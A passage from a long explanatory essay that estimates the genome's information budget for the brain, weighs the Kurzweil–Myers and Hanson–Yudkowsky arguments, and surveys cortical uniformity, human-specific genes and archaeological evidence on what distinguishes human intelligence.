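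The brain's share is also uncertain. Around four-fifths of human genes are active in the brain, but most are active in other organs too. Only about one gene in eight is markedly more active in the brain than elsewhere. The table gives estimates under the most and least generous assumptions at each step.

| What remains | High estimate | Low estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sequence at 2 bits per base | 775 MB | 775 MB |
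| After allowing for repetition | 620 MB | 390 MB |
| After removing DNA without known function | 500 MB | 64 MB |
| After removing genes not concerned with the brain | 400 MB | 8 MB |

The 64 megabytes are 8.2 percent of the whole sequence, because the DNA that selection preserves lies almost entirely outside the repeats. Multiplying the 64 megabytes by the generous estimate of the brain's share gives about 50 megabytes. The recipe for the brain is therefore probably between 8 and 50 megabytes, a range that includes Carmack's 40. At forty characters a line, that is 200,000 to 1.25 million lines of code.

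Even these figures are probably too high. Several triplets of bases can code for the same amino acid, so a list of all 20,000 or so human proteins would take up less than 6 megabytes. The DNA that switches genes on and off often works with many different sequences.

### Windows Vista and 1,000 insights

In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky argued from the size of the genome that the brain was "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system. He said that at least 90 percent of the genome's 750 megabytes was junk and that the remaining 30,000 genes (the count is now nearer 20,000) had to build the whole body. But he also thought the brain probably involved 1,000 deep mathematical insights into intelligence, which people would have to understand before they could build a mind.

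Vista had roughly 50 million lines of code, or 2 gigabytes at forty characters a line, so the comparison of length is correct. But its length is a poor measure of how complex an operating system has to be. A commenter on the 2012 essay mentioned a project that aimed to do the work of Windows, Office, a browser and an email program in 20,000 lines. That is about 0.8 megabytes, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain.

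The essay was Chris Hallquist's *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (2012), written after he had transcribed parts of the debate. Hallquist, who had studied philosophy and some neuroscience, objected to the idea that something so small and so powerful must embody many deep insights. He compared the brain to a version of Windows that programmers had squeezed into much less space. He thought they would reuse code wherever they could, and that many of their tricks would not help make a more powerful operating system.

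Several readers disagreed. One replied that programmers build more powerful and general systems by making the same code do many jobs. Another said that in Solomonoff's framework, finding a much shorter version of Windows is the same as finding a deep insight into operating systems. This is true of regularities that also occur elsewhere, but a program can also save space through coincidences that have no wider use. We can't tell from a program's length which kind of saving it contains. Eight megabytes could hold 1,000 insights at 200 lines each, or ten insights and many descriptions of parts.

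Hallquist also thought that each region of the brain probably had its own wiring, some of it quite complicated. For example, animals locate sounds with neurons that fire when signals from both ears reach them at once. The fibres leading to these neurons differ in length, so each neuron responds to a different delay between the ears, and so to a different direction. Growing this specialised circuit may take little more than a rule that varies the lengths of the fibres. A few megabytes could hold the instructions for many such circuits, so Hallquist and Yudkowsky could both be right.

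### Does the cell make the recipe longer?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a more exact estimate in August 2010. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he thought that removing redundancy and applying lossless compression would reduce the genome to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which he equated to a million lines of code. But 50 million bytes is only 0.13 bits per base, and no lossless program compresses the genome nearly that much. To reach that size, he would have to discard most of the genome, as in the low estimate above. That would be reasonable, and his answer falls within the likely range.

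PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, called the premise utterly false. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, not the brain's design. The brain then develops through interactions between cells, few of which anyone understands. Kurzweil answered that he was making an argument about information, not proposing to reconstruct the brain from DNA. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that measuring the information in a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of the process it starts, just as counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information it takes to make Microsoft Word.

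The invariance theorem separates what is right in this objection from what is wrong. A cell is the computer that reads the genome. To move the recipe to an ordinary computer, we would have to add a program that simulates the cell, so

K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(fertilised egg without its genome) + K(chemistry and the womb) + K(chance events) + c

The egg's contribution is probably small, though Myers is right that the extra terms aren't zero. The genome already describes nearly all of the egg's proteins, so the simulation mainly needs the amount of each. For 20,000 proteins at ten bits each, that is 25 kilobytes. The egg's mitochondria, which supply its energy, have their own DNA, but only about 4 kilobytes of it. Chemical marks on the genome can also affect which genes are active. The most common kind can occur at about 28 million places, so recording which places are marked would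 take at most 3.5 megabytes, and the embryo erases most of these marks in its first days. The egg's layout can't hold a detailed plan either, because an early embryo can split in two and become identical twins.

The cell doesn't seem to contain anything specific to intelligence either. Bacteria given the human insulin gene make human insulin, so even very distant relatives read DNA in nearly the same way. Information about how to build a clever brain could in theory pass from mother to child outside the DNA, but biologists know of no channel that carries much of it. The laws of chemistry are short and are the same for every organism. The womb provides nutrients and hormones, but it also develops from a human genome.

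Chance matters more to Myers's argument. Kurzweil had pointed out that the cerebellum, a region that helps with skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. Myers agreed that the brain has many repeated elements, but said that each pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. Reproducing one particular brain would require a record of the chance events in its growth. But identical twins both learn to talk even though different chance events shape their brains. If almost any set of chance events can produce a working brain, a simulation can generate them with a few lines of pseudorandom code.

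Interactions between cells can make the outcome very intricate without adding information. A commenter on *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* compares this to the busy beaver problem, which is to find how long a tiny program can run before it stops. One machine runs for 47,176,870 steps, all determined by its ten instructions, just as a few instructions determine every digit of pi.

Myers's chip analogy is correct for the trained mind, since the genome doesn't contain French any more than a chip contains Microsoft Word. But programmers had to write Word, while children learn French without anyone writing it into them. The essay about encoding the brain in DNA similarly compares the environment to a vast standard library of ready-made code that evolution can use. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child will acquire the concept of a bear, although the genome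 has no description of one. The environment provides most of the information in these cases, and developers can provide much of it to a machine too. This would be harder if human learning depended on things that machines lack, such as a body or years of attention from parents.

The cell does create one serious difficulty, which is the amount of computation needed to simulate it. Chemistry folds proteins and moves molecules without adding to the genome's length, but simulating every molecule in a growing embryo is far beyond any computer. Engineers would need a program that produces the resulting circuits without simulating the chemistry. Such a program might be shorter than the genome, because it wouldn't have to build living cells, or longer, because it would have to specify things that chemistry does unaided. The bound on K doesn't apply to the fastest usable program.

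### The genomic bottleneck

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, calculates that a table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible connection among about 10^11 neurons would take 10^22 bits. Listing only the 10^14 or so connections that exist takes less storage. De Domenico allows 64 bits to identify each neuron and gets about 1.3 × 10^16 bits. But 37 bits are enough to identify one neuron among 10^11, so a list of each neuron's targets could take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the whole genome holds, and at least nine million times the brain's likely share of it.

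In some small animals, the genome has room for a full table of the connections between neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all its possible connections has only about 90,000 entries. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, enough to store the table more than 2,000 times. Humans have vastly more neurons, but the human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's.

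So the human genome must specify the brain's connections mostly through rules. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Other rules rely on chemical markers on cell surfaces, so that a growing fibre attaches to one type of neuron and not another. Learning then changes these connections.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. On this view, animals learn fast because they start life with highly structured brains, and evolution has compressed that structure into rules. The small genome therefore leads Zador to expect compressed innate abilities rather than the compact general learner that Byrnes expects.

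Both conclusions fit the numbers, because a few megabytes can hold a general learning algorithm, a collection of instincts, or both. Zador's view is most convincing for animals such as spiders, which build webs without being taught, and less convincing for human mathematics, which genes could not have specified in advance.

### Compressing a network through a smaller one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small set of rules could build a network that works before it has any experience. Their p-network (for "phenotype") performed a task such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller g-network (for "genome") generated the p-network's weights. Each neuron in the p-network had a binary label, like a set of molecular tags. The g-network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them.

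The team trained the p-network for a few steps, then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could. They replaced the p-network's weights with this approximation, trained it again and repeated the cycle. At the end they tested a p-network that came straight from the g-network, with no further training. The aim was to keep both the initial error and the size of the genome low:

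J = E₀(G) + γ H(G)

Here G is the g-network, E₀ is the p-network's error before it learns anything, and H is the information in G, which the team approximated by counting G's adjustable numbers. A larger γ gives more weight to keeping the genome small. The tasks below each have ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
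| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the generated weights among the connections of the digit network, its initial score fell to chance. The g-network had therefore captured the pattern of the connections, not just the typical range of their strengths.

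These results support Zador's claim that innate skills compress well, but they give little support to the idea that compression produces general intelligence. The team had hoped that the bottleneck would preserve features useful for other tasks. On pictures of clothing, however, a network generated from the rules for digits learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The photograph network started with a higher score but then improved no faster than usual. On pictures of house numbers, generating its early layers from the compressed rules worked better than copying the original trained weights, but generating the last two layers hurt performance.

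The compression ratios are also far below what a brain would need if the genome had to specify every connection. A factor of 322 is less than halfway to 600,000 on a logarithmic scale. Larger networks may compress further, and the genome doesn't need to encode anything that experience will supply. Unlike evolution, the procedure has the advantage of copying the results of learning straight into the genome.

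The team also modelled a population in which accuracy at the task determined survival. Within several dozen generations, individuals with good innate performance displaced those that had to learn everything. The team points out that this doesn't explain why mammals stay helpless for so long after birth.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, June 2026) applied the idea to a network made of copied modules. A *reservoir* is a network whose internal connections stay fixed while only its outputs are trained. In one task, the network received a stream of bits and had to report whether the last two, three, four or more of them contained an odd number of ones. In the other, it had to report whether the latest bit matched the one a given number of steps earlier.

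The researchers trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons on the two-bit version. Once its accuracy exceeded 98 percent, they copied its internal and input connections into a second module for the three-bit version, and so on. Earlier work had shown that copying the links from one module to the next failed, so the researchers either trained each set of links directly or had a g-network generate them all from three numbers identifying the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module's position.

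With 80 neurons per module, each set of links has 6,400 weights. A network that handles up to 40 bits has 38 sets, or about 243,000 weights to train directly. The g-network needs only about 3,000 adjustable numbers at the reported dimensions, and its size hardly grew with the difficulty of the task. The links it generated were also similar from module to module. Two to six underlying patterns were enough to reconstruct the links of the first 30 modules with 90 percent fidelity, whereas directly trained links needed more than 25. Networks with small modules were also more robust to random disturbances when the g-network had generated their links.

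This answers part of Myers's point about snowflakes. He said that a brain of identical neurons wouldn't work, and in this experiment identical links didn't work either. But a tiny generator could produce the necessary pattern of differences. Counting ones is an unusually favourable case, because each added bit requires the same operation again. Hamidi and colleagues also trained the g-network by the usual error-correcting method, not by evolution, and some g-networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

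### What evolution could add in six million years

The genome bound covers everything evolution has stored since life began. A tighter bound might apply to what evolution added after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said five million years weren't enough for major changes to the brain's architecture, and called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake".

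A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each couple has four children and selection lets the best two become parents. Picking half of the candidates supplies at most one bit of information, the same as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Six million years at 25 years a generation is 240,000 generations, so evolution could have added at most 240,000 bits. That is 30 kilobytes, or about 750 lines of code.

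Robert Worden proposed a still lower limit in a 1995 paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. He argued that a species can gain only a few bits per generation in total, and any one part of the body only a fraction of a bit. He concluded that the design of the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes, or a sixth of a bit per generation in the calculation above. He thought this was too little for a new language organ, unless it drew heavily on abilities that other primates already had.

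The physicist David MacKay found that sexual reproduction could let a population gain information much faster. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and the animals with the most good positions survive. Without sex, a child is a copy of one parent with some mutations, and the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of both parents' positions, so the number of good positions varies among siblings in proportion to √G. Selecting the better half improves many positions at once, and the population can gain something like √G bits per generation.

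If the brain's recipe is 8 megabytes, G is 64 million and √G is 8,000. At 8,000 bits per generation, selection could add 240 megabytes over 240,000 generations. That is thirty times the recipe itself, so the limit would no longer rule anything out. But MacKay's model is generous, because it assumes that every position contributes separately, that selection acts on the total with perfect accuracy, and that there is always enough variation to select from.

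Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik derived a more general limit in 2022. They measured information by how far selection moves a population from the state it would reach by chance, and proved that this information can grow no faster than the population size multiplied by the cost of selection. The cost is roughly the fitness a population loses because its members aren't equally successful. With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of about one bit, the limit would be 10,000 bits per generation, similar to MacKay's rate. Their proof holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination, but human ancestors may have gained information far more slowly than the limit allows.

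So the one-bit rule isn't a law, and the 30 kilobytes are only an estimate. We can get a firmer limit by counting the genetic changes, however fast they happened. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single bases, and roughly half of these changes occurred in the human lineage. If 8.2 percent of that half fell in functional DNA, about 1.4 million changes could have mattered. Recording the position and new base of each takes about ten bits, so the total is just under 2 megabytes for the whole body. Insertions, deletions and duplications would add to this. But most of the changes probably spread by chance, and many of the useful ones concerned diet, disease or reproduction.

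The addition to the brain's design is therefore likely to be well under 2 megabytes, and a weaker form of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds. Evolution had time for many small adjustments and perhaps some new circuits, but not for a second brain's worth of machinery. A commenter on Hallquist's essay suggested that the common ancestor may have been cleverer than today's chimpanzees, which may since have lost some of its abilities. If so, comparing humans with living chimpanzees would make the human addition look larger than it was. The effect of the new bits also depends on what they do. A change that lets brain cells divide for longer might take only a few bits and still enlarge the whole cortex, whereas a new instinct might take thousands. We can't infer the size of the design that humans and chimpanzees share from the size of the addition.

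### A recipe of known length can still be hard to find

The genome bound limits the size of the instructions for building a brain, but not how much an adult mind contains. Knowing the bound also doesn't show an engineer where to look for a design that works. There are 2^64,000,000 possible programs of 8 megabytes, and evolution has had more than 500 million years since the first nervous systems to find one that builds a human brain.

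Engineers have been writing AI programs shorter than 8 megabytes since the 1950s. The few thousand lines of code specific to GPT-3 took up perhaps 200 kilobytes. So the fact that a program is shorter than the genome's instructions for the brain is no evidence that it is close to human intelligence. Anyone who uses the genome's size in a forecast also needs to estimate how much searching it would take to find the right program.

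Kurzweil predicted in 2010 that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. Myers objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists already knew or still had to learn, and that no one can predict a date from exponential growth without a starting value. This objection is better than the one about the cell because it concerns how much effort it would take to find those principles.

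Yudkowsky came close to admitting this in the 2011 debate. He said we know why a star would be hard to build, because someone would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. A mind seems hard to build because nobody knows how, and the task might turn out to be easy once people stop being confused about it. He guessed that about ten more major insights were needed, "definitely not one, not a thousand", which fits his figure of 1,000 only if people had already found about 990. He reached this number by comparing an encyclopedia of cognitive science with what seemed to be missing, using Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight. He called it an intuitive judgement, and it could not have come from measuring the genome.

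## Whether the cortex is uniform, and what separates humans from other apes

The length of the genome doesn't show whether the brain is structurally simple, so we have to look at the tissue. Most of the dispute is about the cortex, whose apparent uniformity is one of Byrnes's main reasons for believing in a simple core.

### Mountcastle's proposal

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down through the layers, the neurons it passed tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as a light touch on one patch of skin. When it went in at a slant, the responses changed in abrupt steps. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns.

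"An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function" (1978) proposed that all columns of the cortex do essentially the same thing. The smallest columns, called minicolumns, are chains of about 100 neurons that run through all the cortex's layers. On this account, visual cortex deals with vision only because the eyes send it signals. The proposal claims both that the columns contain the same parts, which can be tested with a microscope, and that they carry out the same computation, which cannot. The argument for a single learning algorithm requires the second claim.

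An early count supported the first claim. In 1980, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in a strip of fixed width through the cortex of mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans. They found about 110 nearly everywhere, but more than twice that in the primary visual cortex of primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel later found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold among primate species. So columns don't have a standard number of neurons, though a circuit can gain or lose neurons without changing what it computes.

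### Rerouting the senses

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested the second claim on ferrets, whose brains are still forming connections at birth. In newborn ferrets, the researchers destroyed some of the usual targets of fibres from the eye and disconnected the brain's relay station for sound from the ears. Fibres from the eye then grew into the relay station, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets were adults, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do. Neurons that responded most strongly to similar angles also formed clusters, though less orderly ones than in normal visual cortex.

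In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. They had rewired only one side of each brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light, and showed the light only where the normal side could detect it. When they then flashed the light where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets could also detect striped patterns with the rewired side, but they needed coarser stripes than they did with the normal side.

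The poorer acuity might be due to the auditory cortex itself or only to which fibres reached it. Either way, the experiment shows that one sensory area can perform much of another's function, but not that the frontal cortex, which handles planning, uses the same procedure as the sensory areas.

Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a camera to a chair with 400 vibrating points that pressed the image onto the sitter's back. After practice, blind volunteers could recognise telephones, cups and faces. In people blind from early life, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes them misread the letters.

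Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, in "Against cortical reorganisation" (2023), reviewed the classic experiments of this kind and argued that no area had taken on a wholly new function. In their view, each area already had weak connections and abilities that could grow stronger once it lost its main input, and the cortex can't learn to do just anything at any age. This reading fits the ferrets' crude vision. It still implies that the abilities of different areas overlap a great deal, but it is a weaker claim than Mountcastle's.

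### Where the cortex differs from place to place

Local brain damage can remove one ability and leave others intact. In 1983 the neuropsychologist Josef Zihl described a woman who could no longer see movement after damage on both sides of her brain. She had trouble pouring tea because the liquid looked frozen. Other patients lose colour vision or the ability to recognise faces. But damage to an adult's brain can't show whether a specialised area was innate. For example, damage to the patch of cortex that recognises written words can destroy the ability to read, even though humans have no genes specifically for reading.

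Damage in infancy is more informative, because the rest of the brain has years to take over. Martha Farah and her colleagues reported in 2000 on a boy who had meningitis when he was a day old. At sixteen he still couldn't recognise faces, though he recognised most objects fairly well. Elissa Newport and her colleagues studied 15 young people who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth. They had grown up with normal language, but it had settled in the right hemisphere, in the mirror image of its usual position. Language can apparently move, but not to just anywhere. The boy with meningitis had damage on both sides, so he had no intact mirror-image area to use. These cases suggest that cortical areas start out with different aptitudes, even if they all learn in a similar way.

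Gene activity also differs between areas. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and her colleagues measured it in about 24,000 cells from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, one visual and one that helps to control movement, and sorted the cells into 133 types. Most types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, while most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues surveyed eight areas of human cortex and found the same 24 broad groups of cells in all of them, but in different proportions. The primary visual cortex also had several cell types not found in the other areas.

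### Thousands of cell types, mostly below the cortex

Two atlases from 2023 cover whole brains. Kimberly Siletti and her colleagues analysed more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the human brain and sorted them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Zizhen Yao and her colleagues sorted about four million mouse cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses and 5,322 clusters. There is no single right number of cell types, because each count depends on how finely the researchers chose to divide the cells, so the mouse's higher count doesn't mean that its brain is more complicated than ours.

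Both atlases show far more variety in the older structures under the cortex than their size would suggest. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which control breathing, hunger, sleep, fear and mating, contain especially many types of neuron. By Herculano-Houzel's counts, about 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex and 69 billion are in the cerebellum. Much of the brain's variety is therefore found among the remaining neurons, which number fewer than one billion and make up under 1 percent of the total.

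The brain as a whole is therefore structurally complex, but the cortex is much simpler. It has a few dozen kinds of cell arranged in similar layers, with local variations. This fits Cannell's picture of a general learner attached to innate machinery for rewards and drives. An engineer who wanted only the learner could leave out most of the brain's variety, except where the older structures guide what the cortex learns.

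Thousands of cell types also need not take up much of the genome. A cell's identity depends largely on which transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, are active in it. Humans have about 1,600 of these. Picking ten of them takes about 106 bits, so labelling 3,313 types this way would take about 44 kilobytes. The labels leave out how each type behaves and what it connects to, but they show that a long list of cell types can take little information to specify.

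### An enlarged primate brain

The next question is whether human evolution added new kinds of brain parts or more of the old ones. Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving a brain to free the cell nuclei, staining them and counting a sample. She found that larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay nearly the same size as brains grow, so a primate brain with that many should weigh a little over a kilogram. The human brain weighs close to that, and she called it "remarkable, yet not extraordinary".

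| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex, or the equivalent region in a bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 6 billion (estimated) |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |

An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Ranking these animals by cortical neurons therefore gives a much more plausible order than ranking them by brain size. Long-finned pilot whales may be an exception. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and her colleagues estimated that these whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as people. The team used a different method, counting cells in thin slices, and Herculano-Houzel doubts such high figures for whales. If the estimate is correct, cortical neurons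 alone don't produce human abilities.

Growing from 6 billion cortical neurons to 16 billion takes only 1.4 doublings. In the womb, the precursor cells that will produce neurons first multiply by dividing in two, so one or two extra rounds of division would be enough. *Emerging brain organoids*, a review of research on small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, describes an experiment consistent with this, in which human precursor cells kept expanding for about twice as long as those of rhesus monkeys. The change that enlarged the cortex could therefore have been simple, even if the cortex itself is complex.

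### Does more capacity explain the difference?

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that an increase in information capacity explains nearly all of the difference between human intelligence and that of other apes. Capacity here means how much information a brain can store, and pass between its subsystems, in a given time. The two reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one new ability, such as grammar, reading other minds or reasoning about relations. Each of these theories explains only its own subject, and other animals have each ability to some degree.

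They point out that humans also do better at tasks where no special adaptation should help. In one task, an animal must tip over the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. In a game of turning over cards to find pairs, people can keep track of 12 cards, while chimpanzees and macaques struggle with fewer than four.

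A small increase in memory could have large effects because some patterns appear only in longer sequences. For example, AB and ABA are too short to show that AB repeats, so a learner has to remember ABAB to notice it. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a program that looks for the shortest rule that would generate a sequence. For sequences of up to four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four things in mind at once.

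One of their examples is a bonobo that researchers raised with much the same exposure to language as a human child. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it understood word order. But it had trouble with sentences that contained more items to remember, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

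The evidence for a general difference is strong, but the evidence for an exact threshold isn't. The length of the shortest rule for a very short sequence depends heavily on which operations the program has built in, as it does whenever Kolmogorov complexity is applied to short strings. A learner with a built-in "repeat" operation might find the pattern earlier or later than one without it. Chimpanzees that practised for a year could also recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, so they can hold more than four items in at least one kind of memory. The comparisons also favour children, who get instruction from members of their own species. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the gap and that capacity is hard to measure directly.

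They also attribute the extra capacity to a denser cortex, whereas Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that the human cortex is larger, with roughly the density expected of a primate. The theory could still hold, because a larger cortex would also provide more neurons.

### The case for many specific changes

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in "Darwin's Mistake" (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. According to the journal Inference, they thought the human mind would remain distinctive even without language. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that people can do things other animals can't, but think a difference in degree produced these abilities. To refute Cantlon and Piantadosi, a critic has to show that a larger ape brain still wouldn't do something humans do, not just that only humans do it.

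Changes in wiring are the most likely source of the human brain's power, according to *Keeping the balance*, a review of the links between brain evolution and psychiatric illness. *The prefrontal cortex* compares monkeys with people and notes that the area used for working memory takes up most of the side of a macaque's frontal lobe but sits further back in a human's. The area at the very front has grown enormously in humans and seems to help them link related pieces of information that are far apart in space or time.

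But *A natural cortical axis connecting the outside and inside* explains how growth alone could produce much of the rewiring. A brain that develops for longer before birth ends up with more neurons and more separate areas, which changes the connections among them. Each new connection wouldn't have needed its own mutation. So people who hold either view can accept the same anatomy and still disagree about how many causes it had.

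Cantlon and Piantadosi's objection to a patchwork of adaptations is weaker than their objection to a single decisive one. They complain that the patchwork theory is unparsimonious because its proponents can add another adaptation whenever they need one. This is a fair criticism of a theory that nobody has specified, but natural selection could still have made dozens of small changes. DNA evidence should eventually show whether it did.

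### What the genes show so far

Song, Greenberg and colleagues report in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (2026) that mice and humans share nearly all their brain cell types, in similar proportions. However, the activity of thousands of genes inside those cells has changed. Most of these changes probably have no effect, so the large number of differences isn't evidence that many of them mattered.

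A few single genes do affect how the cortex grows. About 100 genes have extra copies found only in humans, and around ten of these are active, intact and present in every human genome researchers have examined. One, *ARHGAP11B*, makes precursor cells multiply. When researchers put it into marmosets, whose cortex is normally almost smooth, the fetuses grew a larger cortex that began to fold. This effect comes from a partial duplication and a later change to a single base, which together would take fewer than 150 bits to record. *NOTCH2NL* also increases neuron production, while two copies of *SRGAP2* make connections between neurons mature more slowly, which may help to explain why human brains take so long to develop.

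No such gene explains the whole difference. Hawks points out in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* that Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group, also had *ARHGAP11B*. He adds that some past candidates for brain genes were false starts, and that very few genetic changes are unique to living people and present in all of them.

Most of the useful changes were probably in DNA that controls when and where genes are active. *Human-accelerated regions* are stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. The first surveys found 3,171, and later ones found 312 or 1,674, depending on the species and definitions they used. One region, HARE5, increases the activity of a growth gene in precursor cells, and experiments on mice and on human and chimpanzee cells suggest it helped enlarge the brain. But when researchers deleted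 409 human-accelerated regions one at a time, only 15 deletions affected how fast neural stem cells multiplied. By Song and colleagues' count, researchers have firmly tied human-specific changes to a trait in only a handful of control regions.

The genetic evidence therefore supports the growth theory better than the patchwork theory, but partly because growth is easier to test. A laboratory can measure whether a genetic change makes cells in a dish multiply faster, but it can't easily measure whether the change helps a child understand a joke.

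### Older than the split from Neanderthals

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, April 2026) provides the best evidence for changes specific to language. It examines *HAQERs* (human ancestor quickly evolved regions), the stretches of DNA that changed fastest after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. HAQERs make up less than 0.1 percent of the genome and mostly regulate genes.

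The team took genetic variants known to go with higher scores on cognitive tests and grouped them by when the surrounding DNA had evolved. They then tested how well each group explained differences in language skills among 350 schoolchildren in Iowa. About 300,000 variants from the rest of the genome explained 3.7 percent of the differences in how well the children repeated sentences. Adding just 1,763 variants from HAQERs raised this to 7.7 percent, so each HAQER variant was on average 188 times as informative as one from the rest of the genome. Variants from human-accelerated regions showed no such effect.

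HAQERs had no clear link to nonverbal intelligence, which the team takes as a sign that language evolved separately from general cognition. This goes a little too far, because the difference between the language and nonverbal results could be due to chance. The estimated effect was 0.18 for repeating sentences and 0.06 for nonverbal intelligence, each with a margin of error of around 0.05, so the gap is less than twice their combined margin of error. The pattern did recur in other groups, which makes it more credible. Much larger samples also showed a link with language-related measures, but it was weaker, perhaps because those studies used briefer tests.

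The variants may also have affected language by way of brain growth. Casten and colleagues found that the variants are associated with larger heads at birth and more complications during delivery, which could be why evolution has kept them from spreading to everyone. Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language?* quotes the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, who notes that HAQERs arose while the brain was expanding rapidly, so their original benefit may have been brain growth rather than language. Variants that explain differences in language ability among people also needn't be the ones that separate humans from other apes, just as the genes that make some people taller than others needn't be the ones that made humans taller than chimpanzees.

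Eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans scored higher than living people on the team's measure for HAQERs, but, as the team warns, such scores are unreliable across distant populations. It is more certain that Neanderthals had these regions. If HAQERs helped make language possible, that change came hundreds of thousands of years before the first cave paintings.

### The order of events in archaeology

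Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who writes about science and AI, uses the archaeological record to ask whether human intelligence is simple. She reasons that if one new mechanism had produced it, the main human abilities should have appeared close together in time. The table gives rough dates and typical brain sizes for several of them.

| Development | Earliest good evidence | Typical brain size at the time |
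| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaked stone tools | 2.6 to 3.3 million years ago | 450 to 600 cm³ |
| Use of fire | about 1 million years ago | about 950 cm³ |
| Making fire | about 400,000 years ago | about 1,200 cm³ |
| Beads | about 140,000 years ago | about 1,400 cm³ |
| Cave paintings | at least 50,000 years ago | about 1,400 cm³ |
| Writing | about 5,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ |

The first good evidence of fire use comes well over a million years after the first tools. Brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, long before ornaments and painting became common. Constantin concludes that modern behaviour emerged after the brain had grown, rather than with a sudden change in it.

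Toth and Schick, two archaeologists who study early stone tools, see a closer match. They argue that the brain grew in three stages, each accompanied by important changes in tools and behaviour. Other finds fit neither account well, and indicate that brain size isn't the only thing that matters. Barras (2024) reports in *New Scientist* that small-brained relatives of ours survived long after large-brained ones appeared, and that some made complex tools. *Homo floresiensis*, for example, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago.

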